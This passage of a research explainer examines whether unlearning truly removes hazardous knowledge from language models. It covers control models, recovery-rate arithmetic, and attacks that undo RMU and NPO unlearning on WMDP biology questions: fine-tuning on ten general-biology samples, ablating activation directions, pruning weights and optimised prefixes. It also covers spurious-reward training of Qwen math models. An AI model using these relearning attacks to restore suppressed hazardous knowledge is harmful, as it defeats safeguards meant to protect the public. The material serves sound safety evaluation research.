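The most useful comparison is with a control model that never trained on the knowledge and now receives the same further training. If the tested model improves and the control doesn't, the new data didn't teach the answers, and the tested model must have held something the control lacked. If both improve, either the data taught them the answers or the answers follow from things both models know.

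Such a control is hard to obtain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining from scratch without the forget set as the gold standard of classical unlearning, but computationally infeasible for modern language models. O'Brien and colleagues came close to it with their filtered models, which are modest in size. Deeb and Roger avoided retraining by inventing birthdays, which no model knows until it is trained on them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, used a model released before the relevant facts existed. These substitutes are less faithful than retraining. Invented facts, for example, have to be taught to the tested model through a short fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on such facts than on facts from pretraining.

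**Training on some facts and testing on others.** Deeb and Roger split the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove into five sets of 157 questions. They fine-tune the unlearned model on four sets and score it on the fifth. Unlearning suppressed all five, so reversing it on four may reverse it on the fifth as well. If no fact follows from the others, the 628 training questions can't supply the remaining answers, so any recovery must come from the weights. To avoid measuring a quirk of one format, the researchers unlearn from plain text and retrain on multiple-choice questions. Their measure is

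recovery rate = (unlearned model's score after retraining) ÷ (original model's score after the same retraining)

Low recovery rates need careful interpretation because a model that guesses every answer still scores 25%. Suppose the original model scores 60% after retraining. An unlearned model that scores 54% then has a recovery rate of 90%, but a model that only guesses has a rate of 42%. Counting only points above the guessing score, the model at 54% has recovered 29 of 35 points, or 83%.

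A low rate may mean that the information is gone, or that the retraining was too weak to recover it. Deeb and Roger note that some methods are designed to make later fine-tuning slow or difficult.

When a student model learns from a teacher model's output, the control is a second teacher that writes the same kind of text but lacks the knowledge. If both teachers' students improve equally, the knowledge didn't come from the first teacher. For letter counting, Dubiński and colleagues used an unmodified copy of the base model as the second teacher.

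The control teacher must actually lack the knowledge. An unlearned teacher may score close to guessing while its weights, and therefore its text, still depend on the facts. Showing transmission also requires a student that lacks the knowledge. Otherwise, even if only the knowledgeable teacher's student improves, the teacher's text may have carried only a cue that made the student's own latent knowledge usable.

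**Questions written after the model finished training.** New questions rule out recall of published test items. Mao and colleagues generated arithmetic word problems from templates for this purpose. They warn that some of these problems could still appear in a large training corpus. Their training and test problems can also share templates. Another of their tasks uses invented people and cities and puts all the necessary facts in the prompt, so a model has to combine the facts rather than recall them. New questions help less with isolated facts. A new question about an old date shows whether the model depends on a particular wording, but the date itself may have been in its training data.

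Training a student with a different base model on the teacher's text tests how the knowledge was transmitted. If this student learns as much as one that shares the teacher's base, the text probably states or implies the knowledge in a form that many models could use, and a careful reader might find it there. If only the student with the teacher's base learns, the knowledge is more likely to be in patterns that depend on the shared weights, as in subliminal learning. But a model with a different base usually had different pretraining data too, and may hold latent knowledge that the first student lacked, so it needs its own control.

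**The amount of data.** Relearning should need less data than learning. Hewitt and Liang applied the same idea to probes, on the intuition that learning general rules takes fewer examples than memorisation. Cutting the training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 or 400 made their part-of-speech probes more selective, but it reduced accuracy too much on a harder grammatical task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores probes by description length instead of raw accuracy, so a probe that needs a lot of data or complexity to succeed scores worse.

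Deeb and Roger argue that when an unlearned model recovers knowledge after 50 examples, we can't tell whether 50 is few without knowing how many a never-exposed model would need. The type of data matters as well as the amount. Feng and colleagues cite a recovery to 62.4% on the WMDP biology questions after fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set, but in the original paper by Łucki and colleagues, those samples came from the forget set, which covers the subject that unlearning targeted. Ten samples from the retain set gave nearly the same result, 61.6%, and are much better evidence of reactivation because they are unrelated to that subject.

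### When an evaluation supplies what it finds

Feng and colleagues argue that many tests of unlearning add knowledge to the model, which is then mistaken for knowledge it already had. In one experiment, they wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model that predates the benchmark, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions, and its accuracy on the others rose significantly.

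Phi-1.5 can't have held facts about people nobody had yet invented, so its gain was not reactivation. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark. Generated questions may share patterns that a model can learn quickly, such as the right option tending to be the longest. The benchmark also has ten questions per author, so one answer about a person may help with another, unless the split kept each author's questions together. Either way, an unlearned model with the same gain would have seemed to be remembering. Deeb and Roger's random birthdays offered no such help, and the model that was never taught them stayed close to guessing. The problem therefore comes from facts and questions that aren't independent, and a control model never exposed to the facts would reveal it.

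Feng and colleagues also question an attack by Łucki and colleagues that leaves the weights alone. The attack searches automatically for a 100-token prefix which, placed before any biology question, makes an unlearned model answer it, and it raised one model's score to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that getting this share of about 1,300 four-choice questions right takes

1,300 × log2 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

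A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits (100 × log2 32,000), so it could contain the answers.

Their estimate of the information needed to answer the questions is too high, because guessing alone gets a quarter of them right. By the formula for average scores given earlier, a score of 55% takes only about 0.29 bits per question, or some 380 bits in all. This strengthens their point about capacity, but capacity is only an upper limit on what the prefix contains. Łucki and colleagues tuned the prefix on six questions, whose answers amount to at most 12 bits. Any information it contained about the other answers had to come from the two models used in the search. One was the unlearned model, and information from it would mean that its weights still held the knowledge. The other was the original model, because the search also rewards prefixes that bring the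 unlearned model's activations closer to the original's. The search could have injected knowledge from the original model this way, and repeating it without that model would test this.

Feng and colleagues showed that a prefix can raise the score of a model that hasn't memorised the test. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B until it had memorised the WMDP biology questions, used seven of those questions to search for a prefix on that copy, and gave the prefix to the original Llama. Its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix can carry knowledge. Since the original model started well above guessing, the prefix may also have elicited knowledge it already had. Testing a prefix found on a copy that had not memorised the test would help distinguish the two explanations.

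Results also depend on how the model gives its answer. The attacked model scored 53.9% when researchers took its most probable letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. The 25% expected from guessing a letter doesn't apply to written answers, so the 26.3% should be compared with the original model's score in the same format. Still, recovery on multiple-choice questions may greatly overstate how much usable knowledge the model has recovered.

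Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", meaning how much information a test may add, and report results across several answer formats. They also recommend a measure of memorisation, the adversarial compression ratio:

ratio = (length of the text) ÷ (length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it)

If a 10-token prompt produces a particular 40-token passage, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 4, and most of the passage must have come from the weights. A high ratio is strong evidence that the model has stored the passage, but a low one is inconclusive. It's hard to find a prompt short enough for the measure to work on a date, which is only a few tokens long.

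### A worked diagnosis

In a hypothetical example that combines the tests, a laboratory writes 200 four-choice questions about arbitrary facts from one restricted field. Guessing would score 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The laboratory has a model that scored 64% before its developers applied unlearning to the field, and a filtered model that was never trained on the field. It also makes two teachers from copies of the filtered model, training one on the field and the other on sports history. Both teachers then write thousands of recipes.

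| Model tested (all scores invented) | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | Encyclopedia articles on other subjects | 30% | 58% |
| Filtered model | The same articles | 30% | 32% |
| Student, a copy of the filtered model | Recipes by the teacher trained on the field | 30% | 49% |
| Second copy of the filtered model | Recipes by the teacher trained on sports history | 30% | 31% |
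| Filtered model with a different base | Recipes by the teacher trained on the field | 29% | 30% |

The unlearned model and the student look alike from their own scores alone, because both started near chance and improved a great deal after training on text about something else.

The filtered model gained 2 points from the articles, which is within chance variation, so the articles didn't teach the field. The unlearned model's gain of 28 points must therefore be reactivation. The filtered model's flat score is consistent with the knowledge being absent but doesn't prove it. The laboratory should also fine-tune the filtered model on half of the facts and test it on the rest. If it learns the first half and still scores about 30% on the second, absence becomes much more likely.

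The student began as a copy of that filtered model. Neither the articles nor the sports teacher's recipes helped such a copy, so the student's 19-point gain depended on the other teacher's knowledge of the field, which makes this a case of transmission. Averaging 49% on 200 independent four-choice facts requires at least 38 bits of information, which could easily go unnoticed in thousands of recipes. The model with a different base gained nothing from the same text, so it is unlikely that the recipes simply stated the facts, and a search for forbidden words would probably have found none.

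If the student had been a copy of the unlearned model, the same rise from 30% to 49% would have been ambiguous, because the recipes could have either supplied the facts or reversed some of the unlearning.

### Hard cases

Half-learned facts come in two kinds that can look the same. Suppose each fact appeared only once or twice in pretraining, and the model's sampled answers are right 40% of the time. In one model, the right year always has a probability of 0.4 and the three wrong years 0.2 each. This model's weights identify every answer, so choosing its most probable letter scores 100%. Training that only made the model more confident in its most probable answers would bring its sampled accuracy close to 100%.

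In another model, the most probable year is right for only 40% of the facts, though the model is always highly confident. If the weights hold nothing more than this, they contain about 0.08 bits per fact out of a possible 2, and no independent signal can raise the average score above 40%. Both models give some wrong answers when sampled, but only the first has much knowledge to reactivate. Scoring the most probable letter as well as sampled answers will usually distinguish them, and fine-tuning on unrelated text should show whether the second model has reached its ceiling.

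Most of the tests assume that facts are independent, which fails for facts that follow from general science. For example, a filtered model might correctly answer which of four disinfectants works on a newly described virus with a fatty envelope because it knows that alcohol disrupts such envelopes. Even if the virus's name never appeared in the training data, the answer isn't absent, since the model can work it out. For this reason, Deeb and Roger restrict their definition of removal to questions that are practically impossible to guess.

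With real scientific questions, the gain of a never-exposed control shows roughly how much a model can derive. If the unlearned model rises from 30% to 58% and the control rises from 30% to 44%, general knowledge and practice with the format could account for 14 of the 28 points, and the other 14 are evidence of stored knowledge. This split is only approximate, because the unlearned model may also have stored some of the facts that the control derived. Filtering the training data also doesn't prevent a model from giving hazardous answers that it can derive.

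The most awkward result is a control that learns faster than it should. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with probes. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By the usual reading, this made it the least selective probe, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. The paper traces the contradiction to an unstated assumption that when labels are random, only the probe can be responsible for success on the control task.

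A never-exposed model can also learn a hazardous subject from far fewer examples than its developers expected, such as 50 instead of 5,000. The filter may have missed documents. The questions may overlap, so that 50 answers reveal many of the others. Or the model may learn any fact quickly, in which case the amount of data it needs can't be used to tell latent knowledge from absent knowledge.

A second set of facts, invented but written in the same style and answer format, helps to tell these possibilities apart. If the model learns the invented facts just as quickly, it is a fast learner, and the unlearned model's quick recovery is no longer evidence that the facts were still stored. If it learns the real facts much faster than the invented ones, the real facts were partly derivable or it already had some of them. The developers can then search the filtered training data for the facts it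 learned first.

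## Unlearned knowledge that returns after training on unrelated text

In the worked example, which used invented scores, the unlearned model regained 28 points after training on encyclopedia articles about other subjects. Real models have behaved similarly. In 2024, three teams took language models that had lost most of their ability on the material targeted for unlearning and briefly fine-tuned them on text chosen to leave out the answers. The models recovered much of their lost performance. They were small open models, with about eight billion weights or fewer, and researchers now consider the result a known weakness of unlearning. They still disagree about how much the recovery depends on the new text being related to the unlearned material, and about whether any method prevents it.

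### What gradient ascent and RMU change

The simplest unlearning method runs ordinary training backwards. The model reads a passage from the forget set, and at each position the procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Ordinary training would raise that probability, whereas gradient ascent lowers it. For a passage x of n tokens, the method minimises

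L_forget(x) = (1/n) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1})

This loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as a probability approaches zero. Training for too long therefore wrecks the model's general ability, so developers stop early or add a second term that rewards good predictions on a retain set.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is a gentler relative of gradient ascent. Let r be the probability that the model now gives a forget passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and let β be a constant that the developer chooses. The NPO loss is

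L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

Differentiating this with respect to the log-probability shows that each NPO update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods make the same update. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 when the passage is ten times less likely than at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. NPO is more stable than gradient ascent because its updates shrink toward zero as the model stops producing the passage.

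Both losses depend only on the model's output probabilities, so a model that still stores a passage but has learned not to produce it can reach the same loss as one that never saw it. Suppressing the passage may also take a much smaller change to the weights than removing it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) add in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that these methods lower the probability of each token given the preceding ones but leave the associations between different parts of a passage in place. If the model produces the first half of an unlearned sentence again, it may then produce the second half too.

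RMU scrambles the model's activations on forget-set text rather than directly changing its output probabilities. In the version of Zephyr-7B that Łucki and colleagues tested, unlearning had changed layers 5, 6 and 7 of the model's 32 layers. When that model is asked about a dangerous virus, the early layers begin to process the question, but by layer 7 the activations have turned into noise, and the later layers produce gibberish from it.

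The other 29 layers kept their original weights, so they still hold whatever they held before unlearning. In the original Zephyr, the right answers became readable from the activations at about layer 19, well after the layers that RMU alters. Much of the recall therefore probably happens in layers that RMU left unchanged, and these layers only lack a usable input.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare RMU to a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave. With RMU, certain words act as the trigger. They tested this with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. The questions had nothing to do with viruses, but the researchers replaced one wrong option in each with a virus name that is common in the forget set. The original Zephyr scored 58.4% on the ordinary questions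 and 59.8% on the altered ones. After RMU, the alteration lowered the score from 56.8% to 47.3%, and after one version of NPO, it lowered the score from 55.8% to 29.4%.

Early tests made this kind of suppression look like removal. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on models unlearned with CUT, an early form of their method, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make a larger model answer two hazardous questions, one about biology and one about cybersecurity. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. However, the probes used activations that the method had already disturbed, so their low scores may show only that the suppression was active. To find out whether the knowledge is still stored, researchers have to disable the suppression.

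### Ten samples of general biology

Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if anyone can recover substantial accuracy either without changing the weights or by changing them with data that contains little or no information about the forgotten subject. They fine-tuned on small or unrelated datasets so that the model couldn't learn new hazardous knowledge from them.

They tested three versions of Zephyr-7B. One had gone through RMU and one through NPO. For the third they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), an ordinary safety method, to train the model to refuse questions on the hazardous subjects. Nobody expects refusal training to delete knowledge, so it gave them a baseline for comparison. They then fine-tuned each model on ten samples from the retain set, which covers general biology and by definition shares no items with the forget set. These are the scores on the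 biology questions of WMDP:

| Method | Original model | After unlearning or refusal training | After ten general-biology samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.0% |

The RMU model regained 92% of the points it had lost, the DPO model 80% and the NPO model 66%. By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training. General ability, measured on MMLU, fell by less than two points. With 1,000 samples from the same set, all three models recovered fully.

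After training on ten samples of general biology text, the RMU model's accuracy on 1,273 questions about dangerous pathogens rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, or about 400 more correct answers. The ten samples are very unlikely to contain those answers, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights, except for whatever the model could work out from ordinary biology.

The results for the other two models are harder to interpret because the researchers fine-tuned them on multiple-choice questions instead of plain text. Those questions could have taught the models to pick a letter instead of refusing, which would be an obvious kind of reactivation, or taught them test-taking habits such as choosing the longest option. The RMU model trained on plain text, so its result is the least ambiguous of the three. None of the three had a control model that had never been exposed to the unlearned knowledge.

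The same team also recovered the knowledge without any training. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions, found the direction at each layer along which they differed most consistently, and removed it from the unlearned model's activations as the model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly more than the original. This method could have transferred knowledge from the original model because it used that model's activations. But when the researchers estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, using Wikipedia text as the harmless reference, the score was 52.5%, still far above guessing.

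The researchers also deleted weights instead of adjusting them. Setting about 0.9% of the RMU model's weights to zero raised its score to 54.0%. They used hazardous text to choose which weights to delete, but deleting weights is unlikely to teach a model virology. The simplest explanation is that those weights were suppressing the knowledge.

### Public text on the forgotten subjects

Hu and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with publicly available text. They unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, then fine-tuned them on paragraphs of general knowledge. GPT-4 wrote these paragraphs about things named in 15 questions from the WMDP benchmark, and a second pass removed any text that answered the questions. The researchers then tested the models on 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model graded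 the written answers from 1 to 10.

On this scale, a short fine-tuning run on the harmless public text largely reversed the unlearning. The model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from an average of 1.27 to 6.2, compared with 5.92 for the original Zephyr. Three other models, unlearned by changing only a low-rank adapter, started between 1 and 1.67 and finished between 5.08 and 5.2.

The text was harmless, but the researchers had it written about the same subjects that the test questions mention. Someone who has never studied viruses but has just read what a family of them has in common may be able to work out a reasonable answer about one of them. Removing direct answers from the text doesn't prevent this, and without a control model that was never exposed to the unlearned knowledge, there's no way to tell how much of the rise in scores it accounts for.

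The grading is also a problem, because part of the rise from 1.27 to 6.2 may be recovered fluency. Unlearned models often wrote broken fragments, which scored 1, so any training that got them writing sentences again would raise the average. In one published example, the relearned model was asked how someone might compromise a smart home and wrote a general essay on smart homes and their risks. The grader gave it 6 out of 10, one point below the original model's answer.

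Hu and colleagues tested directly whether the subject of the text matters, using multiple-choice questions and a model unlearned by gradient ascent:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.67% |
| Gibberish | 25.05% |
| General knowledge on the subject, in German | 43.76% |
| General knowledge on the subject, in English | 47.79% |

Training on gibberish did not bring the knowledge back, so the recovery wasn't an automatic result of any further training. German text worked almost as well as English, so the recovery didn't depend on particular English phrases. But the comparison leaves out the most interesting case, ordinary prose about something else. Text on the subject would help in either case, so the table doesn't show whether the model was remembering the knowledge or learning it again.

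Their experiment with first names does separate them. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise strings of common English names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared in several places. Then they made the model unlearn a set of men's names until it never produced the pair. Finally, they fine-tuned it on pieces of the original strings that stopped at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared, and prompted it with new lists of names ending in "Anthony".

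| Amount of relearning | Pair appeared once in the original data | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Medium | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| Heavy | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The percentages show how often the model wrote "Mark" next. The pairing was arbitrary, so the model couldn't have worked out from the fine-tuning text which name followed. The text also didn't simply make "Mark" a more likely guess in general, because the percentages were zero for a pair that appeared only once. The link between the two names was therefore still in the weights after unlearning, and it was stronger the more often the model had seen the pair.

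In the same set-up, the model recovered the pair less often when the training text was less related. Training on English text ending in "Anthony" brought back the pair every time, lists of women's names 20% of the time, and gibberish or Japanese text ending in "Anthony" 9% of the time. Without further training, the model never produced it. Gibberish had a small effect here, whereas it had none in the test on hazardous questions.

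Fine-tuning was also less successful the further the unlearning had gone. In a test on invented authors and another on the Harry Potter books, it brought back missing titles and names more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. Too much fine-tuning could make recovery fail too. One model went from a wrong title to the right one and then, with more training, to a wrong title that resembled the one in its training text.

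### Facts that can't teach one another

In Deeb and Roger's test, described earlier, the facts used for retraining don't imply the ones used for testing, which avoids the problem of helpful text. For information the models had learned in pretraining, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning. RMU was one of the unlearning methods they tested. The 88% includes lucky guesses, so it overstates the share of knowledge that came back, but a model with none of that knowledge left would have scored far lower.

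The fine-tuning data came from the forgotten field, so this experiment doesn't test whether unrelated text brings knowledge back. It does show that the unlearning was shared across facts, because if each fact had been erased separately, reteaching some of them would not have restored the others.

Dang and colleagues found that recovery also spreads between whole subjects. They took models that had undergone unlearning in both biology and cybersecurity and fine-tuned them on 5 to 1,000 samples from one subject's forget set. Training on either subject alone brought back knowledge of both. Documents about software can hardly teach a model virology, so this recovery is good evidence of reactivation. It also suggests that a single mechanism was suppressing both subjects.

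None of these experiments compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the data. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) makes that comparison with image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train from scratch. After unlearning a particular set of training pictures, the classifiers labelled about half of those pictures correctly. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten pictures, raised accuracy on them to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never trained on the forgotten pictures started at about 50% and stayed there after the same fine-tuning.

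That control rules out that the model learned to classify the missing pictures from the remaining ones. The effect appeared with many unlearning methods, so it isn't specific to RMU. However, the experiments used image classifiers rather than language models, and fine-tuned them on the retain set rather than on a handful of samples. They therefore support reactivation as an explanation for the language-model results, but don't establish how large its effect is there.

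### Why other text can lift the suppression

Unlearning usually starts from a trained model and moves its weights a short distance. The unlearned weights can be written as w0 + v, where w0 is the original weights and v is the change. If v only hides the knowledge, fine-tuning can restore it by cancelling enough of v, without rebuilding it.

Fine-tuning on other text would do that if v had also made the model worse than the original at predicting such text. The easiest way to improve would then be to partly undo v, which would also bring back anything else v was suppressing.

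Zephyr showed such damage after unlearning with CUT, the early form of RMU. It kept its scores on college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues described as unlearning too much. Fine-tuning on general biology text can repair some of this damage because the subjects are close, but fine-tuning on gibberish has nothing to repair because the unlearned model predicts gibberish no worse than the original does.

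Li and colleagues had encountered a version of this problem while designing the method. They had collected biology papers to use as the retain set, but the unlearning worked better with general Wikipedia text. They reasoned that a retain set too similar to the forget set would make the model relearn what it was supposed to lose. The ten samples that undid RMU came from the biology set they had put aside for this reason.

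This account also implies that training on Wikipedia text should do little to undo RMU, because RMU trains the model to keep its original activations on such text, leaving little damage there to repair. In a related result, Siddiqui and colleagues found that their unlearned classifiers resisted relearning better when their weights were further from the original model's. Resistance was also better when performance got worse partway along a straight line between the two models' weights.

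None of these experiments isolates the repair of v as the cause of the knowledge returning, so for language models this explanation fits the results but is unproven. If it is correct, the same fine-tuning should do little for a filtered model, which has no such change to cancel.

### Free-lunch learning

The idea that relearning some memories can restore others is much older than language models. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Hinton and Plaut gave each connection in a small neural network a slowly changing weight that stored long-term knowledge and a quickly changing weight that faded. After the network had learned a set of associations, they trained it on new ones, which worsened its recall of the old ones. Rehearsing a few of the old associations then improved its recall of all of them, including those it hadn't rehearsed, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled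 the changes from the later learning.

Stone and Jupp (2007) named the effect and developed a theory of it in *Free-Lunch Learning*. They started from the observation that people who have forgotten a language and relearn some of its words seem to recover other words too. They proved that the same should happen in networks that spread each memory over many weights. If such a network learns a set of associations, loses some through random changes to its weights, and then relearns part of the set, its performance on the rest improves on average. This improvement becomes more likely as the number of weights grows.

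A network with two weights shows how this works. The network multiplies each input number by its weight and adds the results. Suppose it has learned two memories:

- Memory A is the input (1, 0) with the output 3.
- Memory B is the input (0.6, 0.8) with the output 2.6.

The weights (3, 1) produce both outputs. The two outputs are arbitrary, so knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. Suppose damage changes the weights to (1, 0). The network then outputs 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so it is wrong by 2 on both.

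Next, the network relearns B alone, with the smallest weight change that gives the right output. This adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so the weights become (2.2, 1.6). The output for B is 2.6 again. The output for A also rises from 1 to 2.2, reducing the error on A from 2 to 0.8, although the network did not train on A in this step.

Different damage could make relearning harmful. If the weights had moved to (4, −1), relearning B would have taken A from an error of 1 to an error of 1.6. But averaged over random damage in every direction, relearning helps. For inputs of length 1,

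average squared error on A after relearning B = (1 − c²) × average squared error before

where c is the overlap between the two inputs, found by multiplying them term by term and adding. Here c is 0.6, so the squared error falls by 36% on average. If the inputs had no overlap, c would be 0 and relearning B would leave A untouched.

The formula shows why a result about random damage can't by itself explain recovery from ten samples. For random inputs to a network with n weights, c² averages 1/n, so relearning ten memories would remove only about 10/n of the error on the others, which is negligible in a network with billions of weights. The recovery in Łucki and colleagues' experiment requires inputs that overlap strongly with the suppressed ones, damage concentrated in a few directions, or both. Passages on related subjects do produce similar activations, and removing one direction per layer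 undid RMU, which suggests that its damage was concentrated. Strong overlap would also explain why related text worked so much better than gibberish.

In the example, the correct output for B is independent of the correct output for A, but not once the damaged weights are known. Someone who has both the damaged weights and B's correct output can infer part of the damage, and so part of A's correct output. Retraining on other forgotten facts, as Deeb and Roger do, may therefore recover slightly more than the unlearned weights alone contained. This hardly matters to an attacker, who has both the weights and the facts. Ordinary prose that the original and unlearned models predict equally well gives no such information about the damage.

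### Where recovery stays incomplete

The evidence on unrelated text is weaker than the phrase "ten unrelated examples" implies, because the figures behind it come from general biology, which is closely related to the forgotten subject. Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with very little bearing on hazardous biology, but the recoveries they single out came from the two biology sets. The claim is therefore much less secure for text of any kind than for text from nearby fields.

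Recovery also depends on the type of test. Hu and colleagues applied their attack to an RMU version of Zephyr. Unlearning had lowered its multiple-choice accuracy from 51.8% to 30.9%, and the attack raised it to 48.1%. Unlearning had also lowered the quality score of its written answers from 5.92 to 1.89, but the attack raised that only to 2.24, and most of the relearned model's answers just repeated a single token. A variant that reset some of the model's weights before relearning raised the written score to 4.84, but multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%. The recovered multiple-choice accuracy shows that the information is still in the model, but a model that can't write a sentence about it is of little use to anyone planning harm, at least until someone finds a better attack.

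NPO resisted fine-tuning on small amounts of data better than RMU did. After fine-tuning on five samples from the forget set, the NPO model reached only 47.4%, compared with 62.4% for the RMU model. Łucki and colleagues took this as a sign that methods related to gradient ascent might remove knowledge more deeply. However, NPO lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. NPO's extra resistance also disappeared completely after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples of general biology.

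Siddiqui and colleagues used their finding about distance to design unlearning methods that push the weights away from the original model's, and these resisted relearning better than earlier methods did. This is the most promising lead so far, because staying close to the original weights seems to make recovery easy. But they tested these methods on image classifiers, and moving a language model's weights a long way without losing its general ability is likely to be harder.

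Dang and colleagues added small random noise to the model's activations on retain text during unlearning, so that a stray hazardous word would do less damage to its answers to ordinary questions. For RMU, this raised the score on the altered MMLU questions from 47.3% to 52.3%. But the models trained with noise recovered their forgotten knowledge faster under fine-tuning than those trained without it. The researchers concede that the noise hides the knowledge more smoothly and doesn't erase it.

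*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tries to define forgetting more precisely. Its method, PINT, trains the model until its activations on forget-set text are statistically independent of the next token. RMU collapses all those activations to one point, which destroys all the information in them, whereas PINT removes only their dependence on the next token. The paper proves that a suitably scaled RMU loss is an upper bound on the dependence that PINT reduces. If RMU's loss reached zero, that dependence would be zero too, because every activation would be the same vector.

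That proof also shows that the guarantee is limited, because a method can make the activations on forgotten text independent of the next token while the weights still depend on the forgotten facts. RMU similarly scrambled the activations but left most layers unchanged. Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of the weights, so a method like PINT has to keep the facts from returning after further training, as well as reach the paper's stated target of 25% on the hazardous questions.

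## How a random reward can change a model

The unlearned models had scored higher before unlearning, but nobody had suppressed the mathematics in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with about seven billion weights. Coin-flip rewards still raised its score about three quarters as much as correct rewards did. They can't have taught it any mathematics, because the training run would have been the same with a false answer key. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that they made the model recall stored test answers. Whether or not that is right, we still need to explain how random rewards can change a model at all, and why they improved this one's answers.

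### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a public set of math problems, with 16 rollouts per question, and varied only the reward rule. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | Responses that earn a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those that match the model's most common answer in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 points |
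| Wrong answer | Those that match a label chosen because it is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | Half of them, by coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Format | Those with a non-empty box for the final answer | 13.8 points |

The wrong labels may have helped because many were close to the right answer, so the responses rewarded for matching them contained mostly sound reasoning. A response also had to reach a readable final answer to match any label.

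Random rewards took longer to work than the others, but they didn't require a 50% chance of reward. The model gained 15 to 20 points when each response had a 70%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward. At 0.1%, only about 1.6% of the groups of 16 rollouts contain any reward, so about one of the 64 questions in each round affected the model. The model didn't change when the chance was zero.

The result did not carry over to other families of models. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models barely improved or got worse under random, wrong-answer and format rewards, and both OLMo2 models made large gains only with correct rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. Only the two models specialised in mathematics, of the ten in the main comparison, gained much from random rewards, and the smaller of them began improving only after about 100 rounds. Models that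 had already gone through reinforcement learning hardly improved under any reward, including the correct one.

### Solutions written as code

Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen mathematics models, unlike the others, often solve problems by writing a computer program. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), one model wrote a few lines of Python. It could not run the program, so it wrote "output: 10.816653826391969" itself and then gave the correct answer, 3√13.

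Before training, 65.0% of the model's responses to MATH-500 contained code. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without code were correct 28.0% of the time. Under random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

A rough calculation shows how far this change of habit could account for the gain. If both accuracies had stayed the same while the share of code rose, the score would have become

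0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%

which is a gain of 10 points, or about half of the 21.4. Even this may be generous, because the model may have been writing code mainly for the problems that suited it. The rest of the gain has to come from better answers in one style or the other. In a breakdown averaged over several rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code.

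The researchers also induced the habit directly by making the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so code helps only a model that is good at it. The format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it excluded responses with Python, but the wrong-answer reward with the same exclusion worked as well on MATH-500 as before. Other habits must matter too, including repetition. Rewarding responses that didn't repeat any string more than ten times also raised the Qwen mathematics models' scores.

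Putting a passage of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, before each question raised the untrained model's score to 68.8%. After training with random rewards, the model scored about 70.8% under its usual prompt. Not every irrelevant passage helps like this, but the result makes latent ability harder to measure, because much of the ability that random rewards brought out was also available with the right prompt. The size of the reported gain depends a good deal on the model's low starting score under its usual prompt.

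### One round of GRPO

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, "policy" being the usual word in reinforcement learning for a model's probabilities over its next token. It compares a group of G responses to the same question by converting the reward r_i of each response into an advantage, standardised within the group:
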